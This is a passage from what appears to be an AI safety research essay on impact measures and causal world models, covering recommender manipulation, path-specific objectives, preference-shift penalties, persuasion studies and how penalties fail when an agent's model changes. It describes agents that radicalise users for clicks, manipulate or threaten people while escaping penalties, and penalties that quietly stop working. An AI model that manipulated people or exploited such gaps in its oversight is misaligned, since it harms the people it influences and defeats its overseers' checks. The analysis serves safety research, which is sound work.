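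A mechanism intervention applies to every round. Suppose the experimenter permanently reduces the chance that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. If the mouse kept going right, it would succeed only 30% of the time, but it eventually learns to go left and gets back to 70%. An object-level intervention, such as moving the cheese once, applies to a single round after the mouse has finished learning. The mouse still goes right in that round, because it can learn only from earlier ones. To measure the mouse's decision rule, the experimenter has to watch many rounds after learning has settled. Measuring it exactly would take infinitely many rounds.

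This reading instead classifies the message and the habit by how long their effects last. If each offer is a round, an act that affects the response to every later offer counts as a mechanism intervention, whether it works through b or t. A message that permanently raises the person's trust in the company would qualify, but a threshold that falls for one afternoon because the person is tired would not. The agent no longer needs to separate beliefs from thresholds, but its designer has to decide how long a round lasts, since a month of daily offers could count as thirty rounds or one.

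The appendix of *Discovering Agents* also shows how arrows between mechanism variables arise. Its example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward. In a two-round model, the algorithm's decision rule in the second round depends on the option it chose and the reward it received in the first. The paper marginalises out that first option and reward, then merges the two copies of each mechanism variable, which leaves a direct arrow from the mechanism that produces rewards to the decision rule.

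The arrow therefore summarises ordinary events that the smaller model omits. In the model with both rounds, the first reward is an object-level variable, and a single lucky reward can change the rule the algorithm uses next. A person's experiences play the same role. A change in someone's habits can look like a new mechanism if the model leaves out their past, but like a predictable result of that past if the model includes it.

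### The thermostat and its designers

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its decision rule if its actions affected the world differently. Whether a thermostat qualifies depends on how much of its history the model includes. The thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on when the room was cold even if the heater cooled the room. But designers who knew that the heater cooled the room would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was hot, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

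The number of changed mechanisms depends on the same choice. Reversing the heater changes one mechanism if the thermostat is fixed, and two if the model includes designers who respond by replacing the thermostat. *Discovering Agents* treats most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. A trained system usually keeps its decision rule when its surroundings change, but training in different surroundings would have produced a different rule.

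People usually adapt once they know what has changed, although habits can delay this. If a plumber swaps the hot and cold taps in someone's kitchen, that person may reach for the wrong tap for several days. A model of the first morning contains one changed mechanism, the plumbing, while a model of the whole month also contains a change in the person's decision rule.

Which variable counts as the decision can also depend on what the model includes. In another example from *Discovering Agents*, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still a decision, but its goal is now the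 thermometer. An impact measure that specially protected decision rules would therefore protect different things in these three models.

It can also be unclear what it means to change a decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses two programs that run identical source code and play the prisoners' game against each other. Changing one program's rule could mean altering only that copy after the code has been compiled, or changing how the code compiles wherever it runs, which alters both copies. The two readings give different causal graphs, and an impact measure would count one changed rule under the first and two under the second.

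### Lucas and shifting rules

Economists have faced a similar choice in predicting the effects of government policy. In the 1970s, they often used equations fitted to past data. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that these equations partly described the decision rules people had adopted under earlier policies. A new policy would lead people to adopt new rules, so the equations would fail to predict its effects.

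The standard example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, and let n be the percentage by which employment exceeds its normal level:

n = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%, past data will fit n = 0.5 × inflation − 1, where n is the percentage by which employment exceeds its normal level. A government that relied on this equation would predict that 5% inflation raises employment by 1.5%. This might happen at first, but once people expect 5%, the equation becomes n = 0.5 × inflation − 2.5, and employment returns to normal.

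The argument applies to any decision that depends on a forecast. The economist Grossman explains that people who form expectations take account of the process that produces what they are forecasting, so the parameters of that process enter the rules that connect their information to their choices. The magazine offers are an example if b is the share of offers that turn out to be worthwhile. If a new consumer law raises this share from 40% to 70% and the person learns about it, they switch from declining every offer to accepting every offer.

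Lucas's argument is useful for an impact measure because it covers changes nobody intended. Suppose an agent starts reminding a person of their appointments, and after a few months the person stops checking their calendar. Data from before the reminders would not predict this. A model that treated the person's decision rule as fixed would also fail to predict that they will forget appointments if the agent breaks down.

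However, the shift Lucas described is a mechanism change only if the model omits expectations. If expected inflation is a variable, it rises from 2% to 5% and the equation for n stays the same. Economists who accepted the critique tried to build models of this kind. They derived people's changing rules from tastes, technology and resources, which they assumed would not change with policy.

The main objection is that these supposedly deep quantities may not be fixed either. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it "mind-boggling" that Lucas and his followers consider such models immune. The models assume that people correctly anticipate future prices and that their plans are all compatible. If people's plans conflict, or if people need time to learn about a policy, numbers estimated under the old policy may again fail under the new one. Adding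 deeper variables can therefore postpone the problem without solving it. Many economists have ignored the Lucas critique, apparently because they think it makes little difference in practice.

### Stigler and Becker on fixed tastes

A year after Lucas's paper, Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* for keeping tastes fixed, claiming that they "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". When someone's behaviour seems to show a new taste, Stigler and Becker look for a change in something else, such as prices, income or "consumption capital", the stock of past experience that affects how much a person gets out of an activity.

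Their approach can be applied to the habit of accepting offers. Let K be the number of trials the person has already had, and suppose that each one lowers the threshold by 0.05:

t = 0.5 − 0.05K

After four trials the threshold is 0.3, as before. But the person has followed the same rule throughout, "accept if b > 0.5 − 0.05K", and only K has changed. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker later extended the idea to two stocks: personal capital, which comes from a person's own experiences, and social capital, which comes from the influence of others. He used them to analyse habits, addiction, peer pressure and advertising.

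The best argument for fixed tastes is that they make explanations harder to invent. If an economist can explain any change in behaviour by a change in taste, no observation can prove the explanation wrong. *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (Rosenberg, 1985) describes tastes as intractable but indispensable, because together with expectations they determine what people choose. Holding tastes fixed forces the economist to find a cause that can be measured. In the example, K leads to the prediction that, with b at 0.4, the person should decline after two trials, when t is exactly 0.4, and accept after three, when t is 0.35. Saying that the person has "developed a taste" for magazines would not predict either choice.

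The usual objection is that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition. An article in Mises Daily makes this objection using the example of someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year. Most people would say that this person's tastes had changed, but Stigler and Becker can say instead that the person's consumption capital has changed.

The seriousness of the objection depends on the evidence for the added variable. If K is the number of trials, anyone with the person's records can check it, just as anyone in the heated room can read the dial. But a K chosen only to make the equation fit is no better than a selector with the values "old" and "new". Economists have explained some differences in behaviour that once seemed to reflect different values, but Stigler and Becker's general claim is harder to test than any particular model of this kind,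 because economists can always attribute the remaining differences to a form of capital that nobody has measured yet.

The views of Lucas and of Stigler and Becker are less opposed than they look, because the models that economists built in response to Lucas also treat tastes as fixed and let people's rules change with their expectations. After the consumer law, one economist could say that the person's rule had changed from declining to accepting, while another could say that the person had always accepted offers when b was above t, and that b had risen. Both economists needed only a prediction, and they would make the same one.

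An impact measure would give these descriptions different scores. If the agent's world model omits expectations, as in the equations that Lucas criticised, the measure penalises the agent for publicising the consumer law, because people who hear about it change their decision rules. If the model follows Stigler and Becker, the measure penalises neither publicising the law nor getting someone addicted to a drug. In that model, each dose adds to the person's consumption capital but does not change the rule that turns this capital into a craving.

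## What do penalties on influencing people end up forbidding?

Recommender systems and chatbots change what people believe and want, and researchers have proposed several ways to stop them from doing this as a means to their objectives. Each of the main proposals needs a model of the person, and what it discourages depends on which parts of the person the designer treats as fixed, as variables or as off limits.

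### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues imagine a system that chooses posts for users and earns a reward for each click. Users click on posts that suit their opinions, and the posts also change those opinions. If emotional users click more predictably, the system can earn more by making its users emotional.

They call this an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has such an incentive over a variable X if its decision's effect on X, apart from its other effects, changes its expected reward. A causal graph allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward. Here the path runs from the posts to the user's influenced opinions and then to the clicks.

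Their remedy is to change the reward. A separate model predicts clicks from the user's original opinions, and the system is rewarded for those predicted clicks instead of the user's actual ones. No arrow then leads from the influenced opinions to the reward, so changing those opinions doesn't increase it. The system is still rewarded for finding posts that the user would like given their original opinions.

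This design computes the reward from a frozen copy of the person's rule, not from the actual person, and it contains no penalty. The system could turn a user into an extremist without losing any reward, provided this was a side effect of showing posts that the original user would have clicked on. Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that their definition does not cover side effects.

### A user model learned from past behaviour

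The remedy works only if the model predicts the original user's clicks. But *Discovering Agents* argues that a model built the usual way, from records of past users, would bring the incentive back.

Suppose the system shows each user three posts, which can be calm or angry. Users click on a calm post with probability 0.5. They click on their first angry post with probability 0.3, but seeing it changes their opinions. After that, they click on each angry post with probability 0.9. Three calm posts get 1.5 clicks on average and three angry ones get 2.1, so a system rewarded for real clicks will show angry posts. A correct model of the original user predicts 0.3 for every angry post, or 0.9 clicks for three, so a system rewarded for predicted clicks will show calm posts, as the designers intended.

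Now suppose the designers train the model on records of past users, some of whom saw three calm posts and others three angry ones. Users clicked on 70% of the angry posts, because two of every three angry posts came after the user's opinions had changed. A model that ignores the order of the posts predicts a click probability of 0.7 for an angry post and 0.5 for a calm one, so the system goes back to showing angry posts.

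The causal graph of the ordinary variables is the same in both cases, with no arrow from influenced opinions to reward. The difference appears only in a mechanised graph, which also shows how mechanisms depend on one another. If angry posts had not changed past users' opinions, those users would have clicked on 30% of them, the model would have learned 0.3, and the system would show calm posts. So how posts change opinions affects how the model predicts clicks, which affects the system's decision rule. *Discovering Agents* interprets this as goal-directed influence, because the system would behave differently if its posts influenced people differently.

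People get the angry posts whether or not the system plans to change its users. It may have no such plan, just as a shopkeeper who stocks whatever sold last year has no plan to change the customers.

A better reply is that designers can train the model differently. Everitt and colleagues suggest having it predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. In the example, the records would then contain only first posts, the model would learn 0.3, and a change in how angry posts affect opinions would no longer change its predictions. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that Everitt and colleagues probably had a procedure like this in mind, but objects that the same graph fits both procedures, so nobody can tell from the graph whether the system is safe. It concludes that incentive analysis based on such a graph is reliable only if no mechanism, apart from the decision rules,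 depends on another mechanism.

The reply also assumes that designers can find users whom angry posts have not yet affected. On a real platform, most people have already seen many such posts, so their first post in the experiment might get the 0.9. The designers would then record as "original" a user whom angry posts had already changed.

### Effects that pass through a delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat the frozen user model as one case of a more general method. The designer first lists the "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent then values each action a by its expected return U, but with the delicate state Z developing as it would have done under some default action ā:

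value of a = E[U(a, Z under ā)]

Reward that the agent could gain only by changing Z therefore drops out of the calculation.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent would have to push them into the river first. An ordinary agent pushes them in. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so the short way is worth nothing and it takes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an agent that moved at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path, which raised its average reward from 1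 to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, since the harm has already happened. But the agent also has no incentive to prevent such accidents.

The designer can choose the default in three ways: by simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how the delicate state develops, or by holding that state at its current value, as in the frozen user model. Experiments can measure the quantity the agent maximises only for effects over a single time step. For longer effects, the designer has to calculate it in a simulation, which requires a causal model of the person. Farquhar and colleagues list this as a limitation, because in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality".

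The method therefore discourages different things depending on what is on the list. In the earlier example of magazine offers, if the list included the person's threshold but not their belief, the agent could profit from messages but not from habits. If the list also included the belief, the agent could profit from neither.

A long list does serious harm when information would help people. Suppose an agent advises a patient and gets a reward of 10 if the patient avoids a dangerous combination of drugs. Giving a warning takes time, which reduces the agent's reward by 1. The warning works by changing what the patient believes, so if beliefs are delicate, the agent calculates the outcome as though the patient had never heard it. The warning is then worth −1 and silence is worth 0. The method doesn't distinguish this warning from a lie that earns the same reward through the same belief.

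The method also permits any change to the delicate state that does not benefit the agent. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the state to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being dropped or used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions.

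Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives without stability, in a simulation built by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and the recommendations were not noticeably less accurate. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues left users' loyalty to the service off the delicate list because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations, and loyalty drifted as fast as before. A designer who worried about compulsive use would probably have put loyalty on the list.

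### Penalising shifts in preferences

Because an agent with no incentive to change people can still change them, another approach is to penalise the change itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this in two steps. First, they train a model on records of what users saw and chose, and use it to predict how preferences would develop under a recommender before it is deployed. Then they compare the predicted preferences with "safe" ones, which are either the user's initial preferences or those the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the second standard the natural shift.

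If u is a list of numbers that describes a user's preferences and x describes the item the user picks, the user's engagement with the item is the product x · u. The distance from a safe standard is

D = Σ E[x · u − x · u_safe]

where the sum runs over time. It measures how much more the user values the items they pick than they would have valued the same items with the safe preferences.

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They gathered 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained the predictive model on three quarters of them. All the users started with similar preferences. Their choices were more predictable in some regions of preference space, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving them there. The next table gives results for recommenders that learned by interacting directly with the simulated users.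 The long-term ones used reinforcement learning to maximise their score over the whole history, while the short-sighted ones maximised only the next step's score.

| Recommender | Engagement, actual preferences | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
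| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender achieved the highest engagement, but it changed users' preferences so much that the items they were now choosing would have been worth nothing to them under their initial preferences. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommenders were trained to maximise it.

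A real designer would have to use the predictive model both to train and to judge a recommender. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised long-term recommender still reached a true sum of 15.52. The unpenalised one had a true sum of 3.36, but the model estimated it at 7.17. The model ranked the two correctly but missed much of the damage. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, which may not happen in every real setting.

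In this model, a person's preferences are a variable, and they respond to what the person sees by the same rule under every recommender. Shifting the preferences therefore changes a value rather than a mechanism. A measure that counted replaced equations would score all four recommenders 0, including the one that the preference penalty was designed to catch.

The preference penalty makes the opposite mistake when a change is good for someone. A person who takes up chess after watching a good video about it departs from both safe standards, just like a person who comes to believe in a conspiracy. Carroll and colleagues accept this and describe their approach as deliberately cautious. The penalty also misses changes that a random feed would cause too, such as shorter attention spans, because they are part of the natural standard. And because the distance depends only on the items people pick,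 a feed of cookery videos that changed someone's politics would score 0 as long as it contained nothing political.

### Choosing whose preferences count

Each safe standard gives authority to one version of a person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine the choice of version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a "cognitive state" θ to the Markov decision process, which covers a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's reward function depends on θ, and the agent's actions can change it.

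In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates this content at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates more of it at +100. Showing nothing is worth 0. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, five rounds of conspiracy content score −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, and converting Bob is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two rounds ahead. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, and argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use it.

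The objective could instead use Bob's initial preferences throughout. The five rounds then score −500, and the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, the same objective rewards it for continuing to show him conspiracies, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The paper calls this reward lock-in. In another of its examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages them. A frozen user model has the same weakness, since it protects whatever opinions the user had when it was frozen.

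A third candidate is the person's final preferences. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant finds that she ends up more satisfied if it soothes her worries about her health, so it does. She is happy with the result, though she might have been horrified by it when she made the request.

But the earlier self isn't always the better judge. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that served his initial preferences would have reason to push him into it.

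They compare eight such notions of what the agent should aim for, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either leads to influence that people would object to or is so cautious that in many settings the agent's only optimal behaviour is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the variables, by adding θ to the state of an ordinary decision process, would not settle which preferences should count. Every change in Bob would then be a value change, but it would be no clearer whether the system should cause it. They also observe that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. Suppose the system shows Bob piano lessons, which he hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be exactly the same, and many people would be glad that somebody had made him start.

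### Answering for other people's choices

General penalties on side effects have a related problem, because an agent causes many of its effects through people. Suppose an agent inspects a house and truthfully tells the owner that a wall is unsafe, and the owner knocks the wall down. If the agent had done nothing, the wall would still be standing. A penalty that compares the outcome with inaction therefore counts the demolition against the agent, and the agent would get a smaller penalty by not telling the owner.

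It might also try to stop the owner from acting. Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it prevents other people from having effects as well as limiting its own. In an extreme case, an agent that had discovered a cure for cancer would keep it secret, because every recovery would count as part of its impact.

One way to prevent this is to exclude the effects of the owner's choices from the agent's penalty. The designer compares two simulated histories. In the first, the agent carries out its plan. In the second, the agent does nothing, but the owner acts as they would have after seeing the plan. The wall comes down in both, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

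This comparison fails if the agent also handed the owner a hammer, because in the second history the owner would have nothing to knock the wall down with. The designer can fix this by comparing at every step, as in the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent is then penalized only for effects that also appear in the real outcome. Without that condition, it would be penalized for pushing a vase off a table even if it then caught the vase.

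If the owner's choices are left out, however, the agent can get the owner to knock down the wall without incurring a penalty. It could falsely tell them that the wall is about to collapse, or threaten them until they comply.

| What the agent does | Penalty if the agent answers for the owner's choice | Penalty if the owner answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a true warning | yes | no |
| Gives a false warning | yes | no |
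| Threatens the owner | yes | no |

So the designer has to choose between two assumptions. If people are treated as autonomous, nothing they do counts against the agent, so manipulation isn't penalized. If the agent is held responsible for whatever people do because of it, giving them honest information is penalized too. Neither column separates the first row from the other two, and it is hard to see how any rule could do so without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

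The second assumption may be less dangerous than it sounds. Restraining people or keeping them ignorant is itself a large effect, so a good enough penalty would discourage that too. The agent might instead try to influence people less, but an agent that says as little as possible is no use as an adviser.

### How long persuasion lasts

Designers could try to avoid this choice by penalising only changes of opinion that persist. This fits the earlier suggestion that a change counts as a change to a person's rule if it affects every later round. Several recent experiments measured how long the effects of talking to an AI system last.

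In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the UK discussed a political issue with a language model that was instructed to persuade them of a position. They rated their agreement with statements of that position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers contacted participants from one of the studies again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

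A measure that waited a month before scoring the conversation would therefore miss more than half of its effect. It would also miss the cumulative effect of repeated conversations. Suppose the agent holds a similar conversation every month, each with the same effect as the first, and 40% of any shift in the person's opinion survives the month. The shift eventually settles into a cycle, reaching 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation, just after each conversation and falling to about 0.7 times that effect just before the next. Under these simple and untested assumptions, an agent could keep someone's opinion shifted for years through conversations whose individual effects all fade.

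The effects of honest information can also last. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor that corrected people's misconceptions with a textbook and a neutral control. The tutor was more effective than the textbook at first but lost much of that lead within two months. Even then, the tutor and textbook groups both held more accurate beliefs than the control group. Teaching is meant to change beliefs lastingly, so a penalty on persistent changes of belief would penalize the tutor more the better it taught.

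Designers also can't rely on the means of persuasion to tell the two apart. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, AI systems told to persuade by providing information shifted people's agreement with UK policy positions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. In a second experiment, the debaters were coached and one version of the AI was limited to human length and speed. That version's estimated advantage was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

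Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI systems persuade better mainly because they supply more information faster. The same ability would make a system a good adviser, so a penalty on its persuasive effect would also penalise much of what makes it useful, though the information it supplies need not be accurate or balanced. The experiments show that political beliefs are manipulable, since these systems were trying to persuade people. They don't test Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion that such beliefs are stable when a system is not trying to change them.

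Evidence about lasting manipulation is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot tried to shift the moral judgements of about 50 people. An index of how far they had moved in its direction rose from 0.087 just after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index for a neutral chatbot also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, and the later gap was barely statistically significant. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied 1,035 people in dialogues designed to be manipulative. It found clear shifts in belief but measured them only straight after the conversation.

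The experiment closest to a change in someone's rule concerns intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be mistaken. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, those who had a reflective conversation with an AI system gained 0.187 points more on a humility scale than the control group. The difference was the same 14 days later, although, given the margin of error, up to about half of it could have been lost.

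People who become more willing to admit error will probably respond differently to evidence on many subjects. In a model that includes someone's beliefs but not their humility, a conversation that makes them humbler therefore changes a mechanism, while one that argues them into a political position can change only a value. A structure-based measure using this model would penalise the agent for making people more open to correction but let it argue for any policy without penalty.

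## What happens to the measure when the agent's world model changes?

Every score so far came from a fixed world model, but an agent that keeps learning will revise its model. An agent that knows only the temperature of a room may later notice the dial on the wall. A penalty that its designers checked against the old model may then give different scores, although neither the room nor the penalty's formula has changed.

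### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc studied this problem for goals in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goals are stated in terms of a world model it has replaced. In one of his examples, an agent that uses classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to before it can plan. A designer could avoid this by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which are the same in every model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the environment, and an agent may manipulate a signal that only represents the environment.

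His own method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. To carry a goal across, he constructs a map φ from the new states to the old ones. If φ spreads a new state over several old ones, its value is their weighted average:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

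where the sum runs over the old states o.

To choose φ, de Blanc also constructs a map in the other direction and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, take an action there, and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict similar observations. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the worse one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

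He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second new square with the second old square, and the fourth new square with the third old square. It split the middle square about equally between the second and third old squares. The right-hand end therefore keeps its value of 1 and every other square is worth 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been the third of the four old squares, the fourth new square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5, and it is less obvious that a designer would want that.

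De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His search also found several local optima, and the method assumes that the agent's sensors and basic actions never change.

### Penalties that saturate and penalties that vanish

The Arbital entry *Low impact* describes how a better world model could make an impact penalty ineffective if the penalty counts affected variables. During training, the agent might have a small causal model in which most acts affect only a few variables, so the penalty steers it towards acts with few side effects. Later it learns that even twitching a thumb exerts minute gravitational forces on atoms across the galaxy. In its model, every act now affects every variable and receives the maximum penalty. An equal penalty on every option doesn't change which option is best, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty. The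 entry adds that this might not happen until the agent is too intelligent for anyone to shut it down.

If doing nothing still scored 0, the penalty would at least distinguish action from inaction. A large enough penalty would stop the agent from acting, and a smaller one would not affect which action it chose.

A count of changed mechanisms goes wrong in the opposite direction, because a more detailed model can turn mechanisms into variables, as with the dial and the heater's wiring. The next table gives both counts for the heated room on an 18-degree morning, again leaving out replacements at root variables.

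| World model | Open the window | Turn the dial | Reverse the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, H, E | 2 variables, 0 equations | 2 variables, 1 equation | 1 variable, 1 equation |
| M, D, H, E | 2 variables, 0 equations | 3 variables, 0 equations | 1 variable, 1 equation |
| M, D, W, H, E | 2 variables, 0 equations | 3 variables, 0 equations | 2 variables, 0 equations |
| Complete physical description | all variables, 0 equations | all variables, 0 equations | all variables, 0 equations |

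With either measure, an agent with the most detailed model chooses among its acts as if there were no penalty. Someone monitoring the scores would probably notice if every act received the maximum, but could mistake a long run of zeros for the record of a careful agent. Early tests could also mislead the designer, because a measure can become more sensitive for a while before it stops working. For example, adding the morning temperature to the smallest model of the room raised the dial's score from 0 to 1.

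The mechanism count is also likely to fail sooner than the variable count. A designer can keep the variable count working for some time by ignoring tiny effects, although Arbital points out that in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny effects soon become large. Ignoring tiny effects would not help the mechanism count, because turning the dial scores exactly 0 once the dial is a variable. The mechanism count can also fail without the agent having a detailed model of the universe. According to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, realistic agents would probably use maps with several levels, thinking about wings when they design aircraft and about atoms when they do chemistry. Such an agent might never calculate how an act affects distant atoms, but it would have good reason to model a dial that controls the heater.

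### Evidence about learned world models

Both failures are predictions from arguments, and no experiment described here has produced either. Some evidence supports the assumption that world models improve as agents become more capable. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovered a world model from an agent's behaviour and found that it matched the true environment more closely as the agent learned to handle goals with longer horizons. This result is experimental and doesn't follow from the paper's theorem, because the agents still performed as badly as possible on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The experiment measured errors in the probabilities of moving between a fixed set of states, so it doesn't show that agents add the kind of variables that would turn a mechanism change into a value change.

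*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such variables. A thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. An agent that kept succeeding after those mechanisms changed would need a world model that tracked what each one does. An agent trained in many rooms with different dial settings will probably have to represent the setting somehow, and turning the dial can then become a value change.

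Learned models can also miss the effects of actions. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested world models trained on records of experts doing tasks such as pushing a block. The researchers held the state fixed, replaced the expert's action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. The results suggest that the models relied partly on what the expert usually did instead of on the action they were given. Low sensitivity to the action could make an impact score too low, although it doesn't necessarily mean that a prediction is wrong. If a tenant always turns the heater's dial down on mild mornings, a model trained on those mornings might predict that the heater will stay off whether or not the agent touches the dial.

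### Scoring with the old model

Suppose an agent's model of the room contains M, H and E, with the rule "on if M < 20". The agent then notices the dial and a frost alarm that sounds if the evening temperature falls below 10 degrees, and adds both to its model.

One fix is to freeze the old model for scoring, so that later discoveries can't change how the penalty is defined. The agent still plans with everything it knows, but the penalty depends only on the three variables its designers checked.

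However, the old model has no dial. It predicts that the heater will carry on as before when the agent turns a knob on the wall, so the act scores 0. The model's good record doesn't rule out this error, because a model without the dial still forecasts the evening temperature correctly while the dial stays at 20. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a family of environments that an agent cannot tell apart using its own experience, however many times it runs. The agent's world model can be exact for everything it has done, while the uncertainty lies entirely in actions it has not tried.

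An Arbital thought experiment gives an extreme example of a frozen model. An agent with vast computing power wants to make diamonds and can only consider universes made of classical atoms. When it sees evidence of nuclear physics, its best remaining explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent sees. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. The frozen model of the room has a small version of this problem. When the heater stays off on an 18-degree morning, the only explanations the model allows are a fault or noise.

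A better version would make the forecasts with the new model and then restate them in the old variables. The new model predicts that with the dial at 16, the heater will come on at 14 degrees but not at 18, whereas before it came on at both. The rule in terms of M and H has changed, so turning the dial scores 1. This is the right answer for the dial, but getting it requires a translation between the models.

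### Translating the old mechanisms

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines one kind of translation. If λ lists the features that the old model assigns to a possible course of events ξ, and λ̂ lists those of the new model, then a linear translation is a linear function Ψ with

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ

so that anyone can calculate the old features from the new ones. For the room this is easy, because the new model still contains M, H and E, and Ψ only has to drop the dial and the alarm.

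But a translation of states can miss changes to mechanisms. On a 22-degree morning the heater is off whether the dial is at 20 or at 16, so both settings correspond to the same state in the old model. De Blanc's map would have the same problem. A structure-based measure needs a map from states in the new model to rules in the old one, which takes D = 20 to "on if M < 20" and D = 16 to "on if M < 16". With that map, turning the dial scores 1 even on a warm morning.

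It isn't always clear which old rule a new state corresponds to. Suppose the tenants had set the dial to 20 on half of all days and to 16 on the rest. An agent that didn't know about the dial would have learned that the heater is on with probability 0.5 on an 18-degree morning. Now the agent knows about the dial and turns it from 20 to 16 for a day. If the translation uses the current setting, the probability that the heater is on at 18 degrees falls from 1 to 0, and the act scores 1. If the translation averages over the tenants' habits, the probability stays at 0.5 and the act scores 0. To change the old rule under this second translation, the agent would have to do something like glue the knob in place. Both translations are reasonable, and nothing in the old model determines which one its designers meant, because it doesn't include the dial.

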